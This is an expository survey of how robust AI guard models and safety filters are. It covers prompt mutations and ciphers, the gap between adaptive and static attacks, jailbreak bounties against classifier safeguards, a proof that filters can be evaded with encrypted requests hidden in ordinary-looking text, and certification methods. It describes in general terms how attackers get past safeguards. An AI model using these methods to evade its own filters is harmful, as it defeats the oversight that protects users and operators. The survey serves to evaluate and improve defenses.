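Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, changed users' prompts instead of responses. They tested 15 models: 13 guard models and a general language model counted twice, once for each of two sets of instructions. Each model judged 100 clearly harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones, so its miss rate is measured on prompts known to be harmful.

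The researchers used four classes of change: typos, disguised keywords, ciphers and veiled expressions, which hint at a request instead of stating it. The first three classes each have several versions, and a harmful prompt counts as missed in the table if *any* version got through. The last column gives the range of false alarm rates across versions for harmless prompts changed in the same way.

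| Change to the prompt | Miss rate, average of 15 models | Miss rate, Llama Guard 3 8B | Miss rate, Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | False alarm rate, Granite Guardian 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Typos | 31% | 20% | 5% | 10–27% |
| Disguised keywords | 42% | 32% | 4% | 0–92% |
| Ciphers | 92% | 100% | 100% | 0–100% |
| Veiled expressions | 30% | 32% | 6% | Not tested |

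Granite Guardian is less robust than the other columns suggest, because one kind of disguise made it block 92 of the 100 harmless prompts (last column). It had apparently learned to treat strange spelling as a sign of harm. That may be acceptable in a filter for English-speaking adults who type carefully, but it would be a nuisance for children, people with dyslexia and anyone else who makes typos.

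The cipher results mostly measure whether a guard can decode the text. For a given cipher, many models allowed nearly everything or blocked nearly everything, whether or not the original text was harmful. An operator could block unreadable text with a simpler tool, though this would also block some legitimate uses.

Veiled expressions are the closest of the four to ordinary rewording. Bassani and Sanchez wrote them by hand because automatic methods often changed the meaning. The average miss rate rose from 7% to 30% with only one veiled version of each prompt, so the increase doesn't come from picking the best of several attempts. Bassani and Sanchez didn't write veiled versions of the harmless prompts, so Granite Guardian's 6% miss rate can't be checked against the control that exposed its weakness elsewhere. With 100 prompts per test, differences of a few percentage points mean little.

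### New wording or new requests?

In Young's comparison of public and newly written prompts, part of the gap in guards' scores comes from the different shares of harmless prompts, so the gap does not measure only how badly guards handle unfamiliar wording. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that allowed every prompt would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones.

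Llama Guard 3 8B is close to that case. Its accuracy fell from 51.1% on the public prompts to 24.8% on the new ones, but the share of harmful prompts it caught may not have fallen at all. Calculated from the accuracy Young reports on all harmful and all harmless prompts, that share was 21% to 22% for the public prompts and between 19% and 27% for the new ones. The same calculation shows a real drop for Qwen3Guard-8B, from about 90% to between 29% and 36%.

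Young's result may still overstate the number of dangerous misses. One of the new "attacks" printed in the paper is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access or information), and a good filter should allow it. Young reports high agreement between annotators, but two annotators can agree that such a prompt is harmful even if some operators' policies would allow it.

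Young also tested the guards on the same prompts with seven different sets of instructions. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by only 1.0 percentage point, while ShieldGemma 2B's varied by 20.7. Qwen3Guard did badly on Young's new prompts, even though its accuracy barely changed when the instructions were reworded.

### Separating wording from noise

Some language models give different answers to the same input on different runs. A verdict that changes after rewording could therefore have changed by chance, so a good test also measures how often the verdict changes when the same input is run again.

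*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight automatic judges, including two guard models, on 600 replies, half of them harmful and half refusals. It added short passages that changed the tone or framing without altering the reply itself. Most judges rarely changed their verdicts. No addition flipped more than 1.2% of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's correct verdicts, which is within the 1.5% disagreement between its repeated runs. But one kind of framing turned 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's correct "unsafe" verdicts into "safe", although repeated runs on the same framed replies disagreed only 0.3% of the time.

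GPT-4o-mini was even more vulnerable, at 19.9% for its worst addition, but different grading instructions that told it to judge only the content reduced this to 1.7%. Operators may therefore be able to fix some of these failures without retraining if the guard accepts written instructions.

Feng and colleagues found that some guard models, including Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, treat refusal wording as a sign of safety. A likely cause is the training data. In one widely used dataset, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful", so a guard can do well in training by treating a refusal as proof of safety. Guards trained on a dataset with more varied safe responses were much less affected.

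In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards that check each action an AI agent is about to take. They reworded only the user's request and left the action and its correct label unchanged. As a placebo, they changed only the spaces. Across six kinds of English rewording, the general-purpose models changed their verdicts at most 1.4 percentage points more often than under the placebo. Four models built specifically as agent guards did worse, with average increases of 1.3 to 3.5 points.

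Translation had a larger effect than rewording within English. The same four guards changed their verdicts 2.9 to 7.7 percentage points more often than under the placebo. Nemotron Nano 9B, a smaller general model, had a catch rate for unsafe actions 7.4 percentage points lower when the request was in Amharic. A filter can therefore be fairly stable within English and still work differently for speakers of other languages.

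These numbers look far better than the 50% from Pinneri and Louizos, but the tests differ in two ways that affect the comparison. Demirkiran and Ernstberger report the average share of verdicts that changed, while a label flip rate counts an original if any of its paraphrases changes the verdict. They also reworded only the request, not the action being judged, and a guard can often recognize a dangerous action without seeing the request. The most stable model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons when the researchers hid the request completely. Because the request made no difference to its verdicts, its score doesn't show whether it can recognize the same meaning in different words.

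### Using harmless paraphrases to control false alarms

Paraphrases can also be used to set a threshold. Punjabi, in *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (2026), treats a filter as a statistical test of the hypothesis that a prompt is harmless. The test assumes that the scores of a harmless prompt and its harmless paraphrases are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to come in any order. A filter that responds only to meaning should come close to satisfying this assumption.

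Take a prompt $x$ with harm score $s(x)$ and $m$ harmless paraphrases $x_1, \dots, x_m$ for comparison. The usual rank-based p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\, j : s(x_j) \ge s(x) \,\}}{m+1}.$$

Suppose nine harmless paraphrases of "How do I kill a Python process?" have harm scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.22, 0.30 and 0.41. If a prompt scores 0.35, one paraphrase scores higher, so the prompt's p-value is (1 + 1)/10, or 0.2. If a prompt scores 0.60, no paraphrase scores higher, so its p-value is (1 + 0)/10, or 0.1.

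If the filter blocks only prompts with a p-value of 0.1 or less, a prompt must outscore all nine of its paraphrases to be blocked. When a harmless prompt and its paraphrases are exchangeable, each of the ten texts has the same chance of scoring highest, so the prompt is blocked at most 10% of the time. This holds for any classifier, however poor, and requires no access to its internals. Nine paraphrases can never produce a p-value below 0.1, so an operator who wants a false alarm rate of 1% needs at least 99. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) uses a similar rank test, with random tie-breaking, to check whether a service is running the model it claims to run.

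Punjabi audited Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI's moderation service, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4 on paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts from XSTest and the hard subset of OR-Bench. At their default thresholds, they blocked between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases, depending on the classifier. These prompts contain alarming words by design, and some of the OR-Bench ones are probably mislabeled, so ordinary users would see far fewer false alarms.

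If the assumption held and there were no ties, the p-values would be spread evenly over their possible values. In the example, 10% of harmless prompts would get a p-value of 0.1 and 20% would get 0.2 or less. In the audit, the largest gap between the expected and observed shares was 13 to 28 percentage points, depending on the classifier. Ties may explain some of this gap, since many guards give large numbers of prompts almost the same score. The rest would mean that the classifiers treat the original wording differently from the paraphrases. That would be a failure of invariance, and it would also undermine the method's guarantee, which depends on the original and the paraphrases being exchangeable.

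Calibrating the thresholds with paraphrases reduced false alarm rates to between 11% and 23%. Before calibration, the five classifiers caught between 36% and 100% of the prompts in JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests. Afterwards, Llama Guard 4 caught 42% and the other four caught 10% to 14%. A filter that blocked prompts at random would block the same share of harmful and harmless prompts, so those four did little better than chance at their new thresholds. Their high detection rates had depended on blocking a lot of harmless text that sounds similar to harmful requests.

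*Conf-Guard* (2026) applies related reasoning to missed attacks. It calibrates a threshold on a collection of malicious conversations, which guarantees a limit on the share of attacks that succeed. Here too, the guarantee requires the next conversation to be exchangeable with those in the collection. That is plausible if attackers keep using the same methods, but the assumption fails if they change methods because the filter has started to work.

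### Rewording by chance and by choice

Pinneri and Louizos say they studied natural variation, not attacks, and most of the paraphrases in this section are also natural variation. An operator can use flip rates under such paraphrases to estimate how unevenly the filter will treat ordinary users. Because anyone can try an ordinary paraphrase, these rates also give a rough lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, but not an upper limit.

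Bassani and Sanchez's results show that attackers succeed more often when they can choose among several kinds of typo. With a single kind, Llama Guard 3 8B missed between 6% and 13% of harmful prompts, depending on the kind. It missed 20% when the attacker could use whichever of the five kinds worked on each prompt. An unskilled attacker could do this with five attempts per prompt and some way of seeing which one got through.

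When Zhou and colleagues ran Llama Guard 4 three times on replies with the most damaging framing, its verdict flipped every time on 11.9% of them, almost the same as the 12.3% in a single run. Running the guard again would therefore rarely correct the error, and an attacker who found such a framing could keep using it.

A guard model can do well against a familiar jailbreak and still be unprepared for deliberate attacks. The four Granite Guardian models missed at most 2% of harmful requests inside one published jailbreak, but they also blocked most harmless requests inside it. When Bassani and Sanchez reworded the jailbreak but kept its logic, the miss rates rose to between 29% and 98%, counting a request as missed if any of five variants worked. The models had probably learned to recognize the published text, or something very like it.

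Rewording a harmful request helps an attacker only if the request still works on the model behind the filter. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) tested filters on 417 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic, and found that the filters could reliably detect most known jailbreaks. Some advanced attacks got past the filters but were then less effective overall. Bassani and Sanchez tested the guards alone, so their 92% miss rate for ciphers includes prompts that the model behind the guard might have refused or failed to decode.

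## What happens when the attacker adapts to the filter?

Most of the attacks described so far were static, meaning that researchers fixed them in advance and applied them unchanged to every filter. An adaptive attacker designs or adjusts the attack to beat the specific filter being tested. The attack's strength depends on what the attacker can see, what they may change and what resources they may use.

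An attacker may see the filter's weights, its scores, only its verdicts, or nothing at all. Someone with the weights can practice on a private copy. Someone who sees scores can tell that a change helped even if the filter still blocks the message. A combination lock with ten two-way switches illustrates how much scores can help. It has 1,024 settings, and a thief who learns only whether the lock opened may have to try them all. If the lock also displayed how many switches were right, 11 tries would always be enough.

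The changes an attacker is allowed to make range from a few brightness levels per pixel to a complete rewrite of a conversation. Researchers measure the attacker's budget in queries, hours, computing power, money or user accounts. A claim that a filter "resists adaptive attacks" means little without these details and a description of what the attacker knows. For example, LAION's detector of sexual images caught some altered images when the attacker knew only its encoder, but none when the attacker knew the whole detector.

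### Why static tests look better

Suppose a test contains $N$ harmful requests $x_1, \dots, x_N$. A static attack turns each request into one fixed rewrite, $a(x_i)$. An adaptive attacker can choose from all the rewrites they are able to find within their budget, a set $R(x_i)$. The two miss rates are

$$\text{static} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\, i : f(a(x_i)) = \text{allow} \,\}, \qquad \text{adaptive} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\, i : f(x') = \text{allow for some } x' \in R(x_i) \,\}.$$

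If the adaptive attacker could also have found the static rewrites, the filter's miss rate is at least as high against adaptive attacks as against static ones. Static attacks also become less effective once they are public, because developers can train on them. The Granite Guardian models, for example, caught nearly every harmful request inside a published jailbreak but missed many more once Bassani and Sanchez had reworded the jailbreak.

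Between about 2018 and 2020, image classifier defenses that had held up against standard attacks failed when other researchers designed attacks specifically for them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) also used stronger adaptive attacks to bypass published defenses for language models.

### An image filter under attack

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AEIOU*, tested their own filter both ways. Like Latent Guard, AEIOU reads an image generator's text encoder, but it does so at an earlier stage. The encoder contains many attention heads, small units that each extract different information from the prompt before the encoder merges their outputs. For each head, AEIOU finds the direction that best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones:

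$$u = S_w^{-1}(\mu_m - \mu_b).$$

Here $\mu_m$ and $\mu_b$ are the head's average outputs for harmful and harmless training prompts, and $S_w$ measures the spread within each group. A new prompt's score is how far each head's output extends along that head's direction $u$, averaged over all heads.

On static tests, the filter missed 1.7% of harmful prompts and blocked 0.85% of harmless ones. Even a version trained without any attacks caught at least 98% of the prompts from each of five published attack methods. The false alarm rate would probably be higher in real use, because the harmless test prompts were photo captions and the researchers had removed every caption with a sensitive word.

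They then ran two adaptive attacks on 100 harmful target prompts. One attacker could only submit prompts and see the results. The other also had a copy of the text encoder and knew how AEIOU worked. The table shows how often each obtained a harmful image, as judged by a majority of three people. ESD is a separate defense that retrains the generator to make it less able to produce such images.

| Protection | Attacker who sees only outputs | Attacker who has the encoder and knows AEIOU |
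|---|---|---|
| Word check only | 46% | 75% |
| ESD | 5% | 10% |
| AEIOU | 0% | 28% |
| AEIOU retrained on 25 successful attacks | 0% | 6% |
| AEIOU plus ESD | 0% | 0% |

AEIOU caught more than 99% of the ready-made prompts from the method in the right-hand column. Once the method took AEIOU's score into account, it succeeded on 28 of 100 targets, still far below 75. The attack then needed nearly 50 gigabytes of memory instead of less than 10, and the successful prompts were further from the original meaning.

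I would give the zeros less weight. With 100 targets, a true success rate of 3% would produce no successes about one time in twenty. Wang and colleagues think the attack based only on outputs failed because it replaced only a few words per prompt, so an attacker free to reword the whole prompt might do better. The attack on AEIOU plus ESD was adapted to AEIOU but not to ESD. The retrained filter was tested against the same method that had supplied its 25 new training examples, so its 6% may not hold against a different method.

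### The arithmetic of repeated tries

An attacker with a small chance of success can also keep trying. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^n \approx 1 - e^{-pn}.$$

If a filter independently stops each attempt with 99.9% probability, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a probability of $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%, of getting at least one through. With 3,000 attempts, the probability is about 95%.

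Real tries are not independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. Resending the same text to a deterministic filter gives the same result. Some requests are also much harder to get through than others. Suppose 1% of requests succeed on 10% of tries and the rest never succeed. The average success rate per try is still 0.1%, but an attacker who makes 1,000 tries at one randomly chosen request has only about a 1% chance of getting it through at least once.

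Learning improves the attacker's odds. If the chance of success per try rises steadily from 0.1% to 1% over the 1,000 tries, the chance of at least one success is 99.6%. But attackers don't always learn from feedback. In Google's tests of its Gemini probes, independent attempts did better on average than the same number of attempts with feedback.

Lockouts reduce the number of tries. If a service closes an account after ten blocked messages, each account gives the attacker about a 1% chance of success, and they need roughly 100 accounts to get back to 63%. How much this helps depends on how easily the attacker can open new accounts and whether the operator can link them.

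Lockouts also make false alarms more serious. At a false alarm rate of 0.05%, a user who sends 10,000 harmless messages over several years can expect five false alarms and has about a 3% chance of reaching ten. Counting only recent blocks would protect most users, but it would help a chemist less, because a chemist's false alarms are likely to come close together.

### Thousands of hours of human attacks

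Anthropic's tests of Constitutional Classifiers gave human testers much more freedom than the attacks on AEIOU had. Sharma and colleagues trained these classifiers from written rules. To prepare the classifiers for attackers who adapt, they also gave a model descriptions of known attacks and asked it to invent new ones for the training data.

The researchers then invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. Participants knew the system's architecture, could use any technique they liked and could earn up to $15,000. They had to find a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

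An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the score of a typical answer from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 submitted reports succeeded on all ten questions, although nine succeeded on more than six. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A filter that strict ought to be hard to get past, so the result was weak evidence about any filter an operator could use.

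In the best reports, participants mainly either reworded harmful questions as innocent ones or drew out very long answers that earned points from the automatic grader. Many of the reworded questions were probably no longer equivalent to the originals. When Sharma and colleagues ran a tenth of the participants' prompts on a model with no safety training, only about 16% produced a harmful answer. The rate was 14% with safety training, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The classifiers therefore reduced the rate from 14% to 0.5%, a large drop but smaller than a 99.5% block rate would suggest.

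A later version was practical to deploy. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The researchers tested this version only on attacks generated automatically in advance, 4.4% of which succeeded, compared with 86% without the classifiers.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a model guarded against questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reported 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of effort. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end of the week, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak. An average success rate over prepared attacks is a poor predictor of this outcome, because an attacker needs only one method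 that works and can then reuse it.

### What the successor changed

Cunningham and colleagues first looked for weaknesses in the older design. Its output classifier read the model's answer without the question, so it could miss an answer that looked harmful only alongside the question. Disguising a request or answer made the model less useful to the attacker, however. Two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduced accuracy even less.

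Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It cost 50% more to run than the old pair of classifiers, so they put a cheaper classifier in front of it to screen the traffic. In the final system, an activation probe does the screening and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The second stage combines the log-odds from the probe and from a separate classifier:

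$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

If a rewrite lowers the classifier's score to −2 but the probe's score is +2, the combined score is 0.2, which is still on the harmful side of zero. Combining the two helps because they tend to make different mistakes, but as in any cascade, it helps only with rewrites that the probe forwards to the classifier.

The table compares four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

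| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Compute, relative to older design | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

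The reduction in compute is large and easy to verify, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the final system's vulnerability rate is based on a single vulnerability. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but one person may make thousands of related attempts while developing one idea. The guarded models also differed, and the target questions and prizes changed partway through the series.

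Refusals fell by less than the headline figures of 0.38% and 0.05% suggest. The older design refused only 0.073% of live traffic when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it with their own thresholds.

Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no method that worked on all eight questions. Participants also found no such method for the two-classifier system, but experts outside the bounty program later found one with substantial effort and automated tools. When bounty participants find no such method, that is therefore only limited evidence about attackers with more skill or better tools.

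### Can a weaker filter catch everything?

Testing can't rule out an attack that nobody has found. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch et al., 2025) proves that, for some language models, no efficient prompt filter can block every harmful prompt without also blocking harmless ones. The proof assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model, which is the usual reason for having a separate filter. The filter's designer can query the model, but the filter can't read the model's internals. The filter must also allow nearly all harmless prompts, of which there are a great many.

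The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but nobody can solve quickly, even with many processors. The standard example asks for

$$f(n, r) = r^{2^t} \bmod n, \qquad n = pq,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are large secret primes and "mod $n$" means the remainder after dividing by $n$. A solver starts with $r$ and squares it $t$ times, taking the remainder each time. With $n = 33$, $r = 2$ and $t = 5$, the results are 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4, so the answer is 4.

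The puzzle's creator knows that $33 = 3 \times 11$, so they can replace the exponent $2^5 = 32$ with its remainder after division by $(3-1)(11-1) = 20$, which is 12. The result, $2^{12} \bmod 33$, is also 4. This shortcut saves no work here, but if $t$ is a billion, it replaces a billion squarings with a few thousand multiplications.

In the main step of the proof, the attacker hides such a puzzle in ordinary text. If a writer flips a coin to choose between "Hi" and "Hello", and flips again to choose between "Thanks" and "Cheers", a reader can recover both flips from the message. A longer text can carry many more. The attacker encrypts a harmful request using the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits, so the attacker can use them in place of the coin flips when generating a harmless-looking prompt.

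The model recovers the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter can't run long enough to solve the puzzle. If it could still tell these prompts from harmless ones, it would be a shortcut around the puzzle, and the argument assumes that no such shortcut exists.

The prompt leads to the same outcome as the harmful request but has a completely different literal meaning. It is an extreme version of the ciphers in Bassani and Sanchez's tests, except that its text looks normal.

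The theorem is about a specially constructed model. Ball and colleagues concede that its behavior may be contrived, but they cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts, which cost more than $60 million, as a case where a contrived weakness became a real one. The warning is fair, but an ordinary chatbot isn't designed to search friendly messages for hidden puzzles. The proof rules out a guarantee that covers every possible model, but it doesn't provide a miss rate for any existing filter.

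They prove a similar result for filters that check the model's output, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Their construction hides what makes an output harmful behind a puzzle. They acknowledge that output filtering is easy when harmful answers are easy to recognize. Readable weapons instructions are closer to that case than a business plan whose harm would emerge only years later.

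The proof also doesn't cover filters that read the model's internals, such as Cunningham and colleagues' probe. As with other disguised requests, though, a probe may still fail to recognize what the model has decrypted.

### Do the 2026 results undermine the proof?

Several results from late 2026 weakened assumptions about which problems are hard for computers. In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Time-lock puzzles depend on a different assumption, that nobody can speed up repeated squaring modulo $n$ without knowing the factors of $n$.

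Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm doesn't extend to hard search problems in general. It also has no practical effect. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

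The cryptographic results are closer to the proof's assumptions. Ball and colleagues note that a quantum computer could break the squaring puzzle, but researchers have built other puzzles from learning with errors, a problem about lattices (regular grids of points) that may resist quantum attacks. Anthropic has since found a theoretical weakness in some lattice problems with extra structure, but it doesn't help a filter running on ordinary computers. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Papers Find Theoretical Weakness in Some Post-Quantum Systems* (2026), exploiting the weakness would require quantum hardware well beyond what exists today, and it doesn't break 2,048-bit RSA, an encryption standard that, like the squaring puzzle, relies on the difficulty of factoring.

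*AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) reports that unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic led the US National Security Agency to urge an immediate move to quantum-resistant encryption, although Zvi doesn't think anyone has "cracked" current systems. A much faster way to factor large numbers would break the squaring puzzle.

Part of the theory would hold even without time-lock puzzles. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, Ball and colleagues need only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Their result then covers every filter that runs in polynomial time, including filters more powerful than the model. Real filters would be no safer if the time-lock proof failed, because the people who beat Anthropic's demo didn't need such puzzles.

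### Making attacks expensive

An imperfect filter may still be good enough if getting past it takes more effort than most attackers will make. Anthropic argues that its demo was easier to beat than a real service would be. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the demo. In normal operation, it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger them and retrain the classifiers after a successful attack. The argument is plausible, but it comes from the company that built the system, and the demo didn't test it.

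Sharma and colleagues add that a dangerous project usually requires many correct answers. Their most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of a project's ten steps, the chance of getting all ten would be $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%.

That estimate depends heavily on which methods the attacker has. An attacker with two independent methods, each with a 60% chance of working, would succeed at a given step 84% of the time and at all ten steps about 17% of the time. A universal jailbreak removes most of the protection because the same method works at nearly every step.

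Monitoring also works only if the operator can see the attacker's search. The better-informed attacker in the AEIOU tests could optimize prompts on a private copy of the encoder, then submit only the finished ones. Anyone can download CLIP, Llama Guard or Granite Guardian and do the same without triggering a lockout. Keeping the filter private prevents attackers from optimizing prompts on a copy of it, although an attack developed on a public filter may still work on a private one.

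## What can smoothing certificates guarantee?

A certificate can cover attacks that nobody has tried yet, because it proves that the filter's verdict stays the same for every input in a stated set. Randomized smoothing, a leading way to produce certificates for large networks, adds random noise to an input many times, runs the filter on each noisy copy and takes a vote. It needs only the filter's verdicts, so it works on models too large to analyze directly. The certificate covers a reworded input only if that input is in the set.

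### From a noisy vote to a radius

Most versions build on a theorem that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019. For an input made of numbers, such as a picture or an embedding, the procedure has four steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number, run the filter, and repeat a few dozen times. The most common verdict is the candidate.
2. Make a fresh batch of noisy copies and count how many receive the candidate verdict.
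3. Convert the count into a lower bound $p$ on the candidate's share among *all* possible noisy copies.
4. If $p$ is above one half, certify the radius below. Otherwise, abstain.

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. A standard normal variable falls below 2.33 with probability 0.99, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33. With noise of 0.5 and a lower bound of 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. The majority verdict is the same for every input within a straight-line (L2) distance of 1.16 from the original.

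The proof works because moving the input moves all its noisy copies by the same amount, and the new copies largely overlap with the old ones. In the worst case, the filter has a flat boundary and the attacker moves straight towards it. After a move of length $\|\delta\|_2$, the candidate's share is still at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, the share could fall from 99% to 91% after a move of 0.5, to 63% after a move of 1, and to 50% after a move of 1.16. Beyond that, the majority could change.

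The travel company's two-number filter has a flat boundary, and "I want a refund" is exactly 1 away from it. With noise of 0.5, the filter blocks 97.7% of noisy copies, so with unlimited draws the certified radius is 0.5 × 2, or 1. With noise of 1, it blocks 84.1%, and the radius is again 1. The certified circle is as large as possible but, as before, it includes "I don't want a refund" and leaves out "Please reverse the charge".

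### What the proof covers

The theorem applies to the smoothed filter, which classifies each message by majority vote over noisy copies of it. The original filter has no guarantee, so an operator who wants one has to run the vote on every message. With 100 copies per message, filtering takes 100 times as much compute.

The guarantee is also statistical. If a tester accepts a 0.1% chance of error per input, up to 1 in 1,000 certificates could be wrong on average because of unlucky noise. At that error rate, a lower bound of 99% requires at least 688 draws that all give the same verdict. A hundred unanimous draws give a lower bound of only 93.3%, which shrinks the radius in the example from 1.16 to 0.75.

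The operator's own vote can also be wrong. At a distance of 1.1 from the original input, the true share of noisy copies that receive the majority verdict could be as low as 55%. If the operator ran 100 noisy copies there, fewer than half would receive that verdict about one time in seven. A cautious operator would treat a close vote as an abstention and decide separately what to do with the message.

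A radius of 1.16 is small for images. Spread evenly over the 150,528 brightness values of a 224-by-224 image, it changes each value by less than one level. The attack that defeated LAION's detector could change each value by up to 8 levels, a total distance of up to about 12.2, which is more than ten times the certified radius.

Finally, a filter's verdict can be the same for all nearby pictures and still be wrong. If the filter misses a harmful picture, the same procedure can certify that it will also miss every picture nearby.

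### Erasing, masking and replacing words

Numerical noise can't be added directly to words, so certificates for text use other kinds of change. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early certificate for prompt filters using a method called erase-and-check, which targets attackers who add text to a harmful request. The simplest version uses no randomness. The filter checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on, up to a limit of $d$ erased tokens. It blocks the prompt if any version looks harmful.

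If the attacker appended at most $d$ tokens, one of the erased versions is the original request. The filter can therefore miss the attack only if it would also have missed the original request. But checking more versions raises the chance of a false alarm. With $d = 20$ and an independent 1% false alarm rate per version, the filter would block $1 - 0.99^{21}$, or 19%, of harmless prompts. The guarantee also doesn't hold if the attacker rewords the request, because erasing tokens then can't recover the original.

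Random masking can cover replaced words. The smoothed filter hides most of a text, classifies what is left, repeats this with other words hidden and takes the majority verdict. Suppose a text has $n$ words, each copy keeps $s$ of them, and the attacker has replaced $d$. If all the replaced words are hidden, the copy looks the same as a copy of the original and receives the same verdict. The share of copies for which this happens is

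$$u = \frac{\binom{n-d}{s}}{\binom{n}{s}}.$$

The filter's verdict can change on only the remaining $1-u$ of the copies. For a filter with two verdicts, the majority verdict therefore cannot change if $p - (1-u) > 0.5$.

A customer could write to the travel company: "I would like to get my money back for the boat tour that you canceled on Tuesday because of rain." The customer could also write: "Please reverse your charge on my card, given that the boat trip never left harbor on Tuesday owing to rain." Both messages have 20 words, and they differ at 14 of the 20 positions.

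| Words replaced | Copies unaffected, 3 words kept | Copies unaffected, 1 word kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 95% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 90% |
| 3 | 59.6% | 85% |
| 4 | 49.1% | 80% |
| 14 | 1.8% | 30% |

When each copy keeps three words, a filter that blocks at least 95% of the copies is certified against three replaced words. It can't be certified against four, even if the vote is unanimous, because more than half the copies could change. Keeping only one word per copy extends the range, though a filter could hardly recognize a refund request from one word. The share of copies unaffected by replacing $d$ of $n$ words is then $1 - d/n$, so this argument can never cover a rewrite that replaces half the words or more.

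A better proof wouldn't solve the problem, because the texts within 14 replacements of the original include nearly any 20-word message that shares six words with it in the same places. Most of those messages have nothing to do with refunds. Even the small certificate covers some wrong verdicts, since changing "like" to "hate" replaces only one word but means the customer no longer wants the money back.

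A certificate from February 2026, also based on hiding words, adds the assumption that the attacker leaves structural tokens unchanged. This is reasonable for instructions the operator wraps around a message, but not for anything the user types, since a rewrite can change the grammar as well as the vocabulary.

### Two recent text certificates

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fills the masked positions with synonyms so that the model classifies readable text. A language model first shortens the text to its most important words. After the substitutions, the method groups the resulting copies by their embeddings and keeps only the largest group, on the assumption that copies with a distorted meaning fall outside it. With ChatGPT-3.5 as the classifier and 1,000 copies per text, the average certificate covered 1.58 replaced words in film reviews, 3.51 in news articles and 1.16 in math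 problems.

Those figures count changes to the shortened text. Replacing one word in the full text could change which words remain after shortening, so the figures don't apply to changes in the user's original text.

The proof also seems to have a gap. It requires two texts that differ only in their masked positions to produce the same copy, which holds if the words filled in depend only on the unmasked words. But CluCERT fills in synonyms, drawn mainly from the lexical database WordNet, and a synonym depends on the masked word, which the attacker may have replaced.

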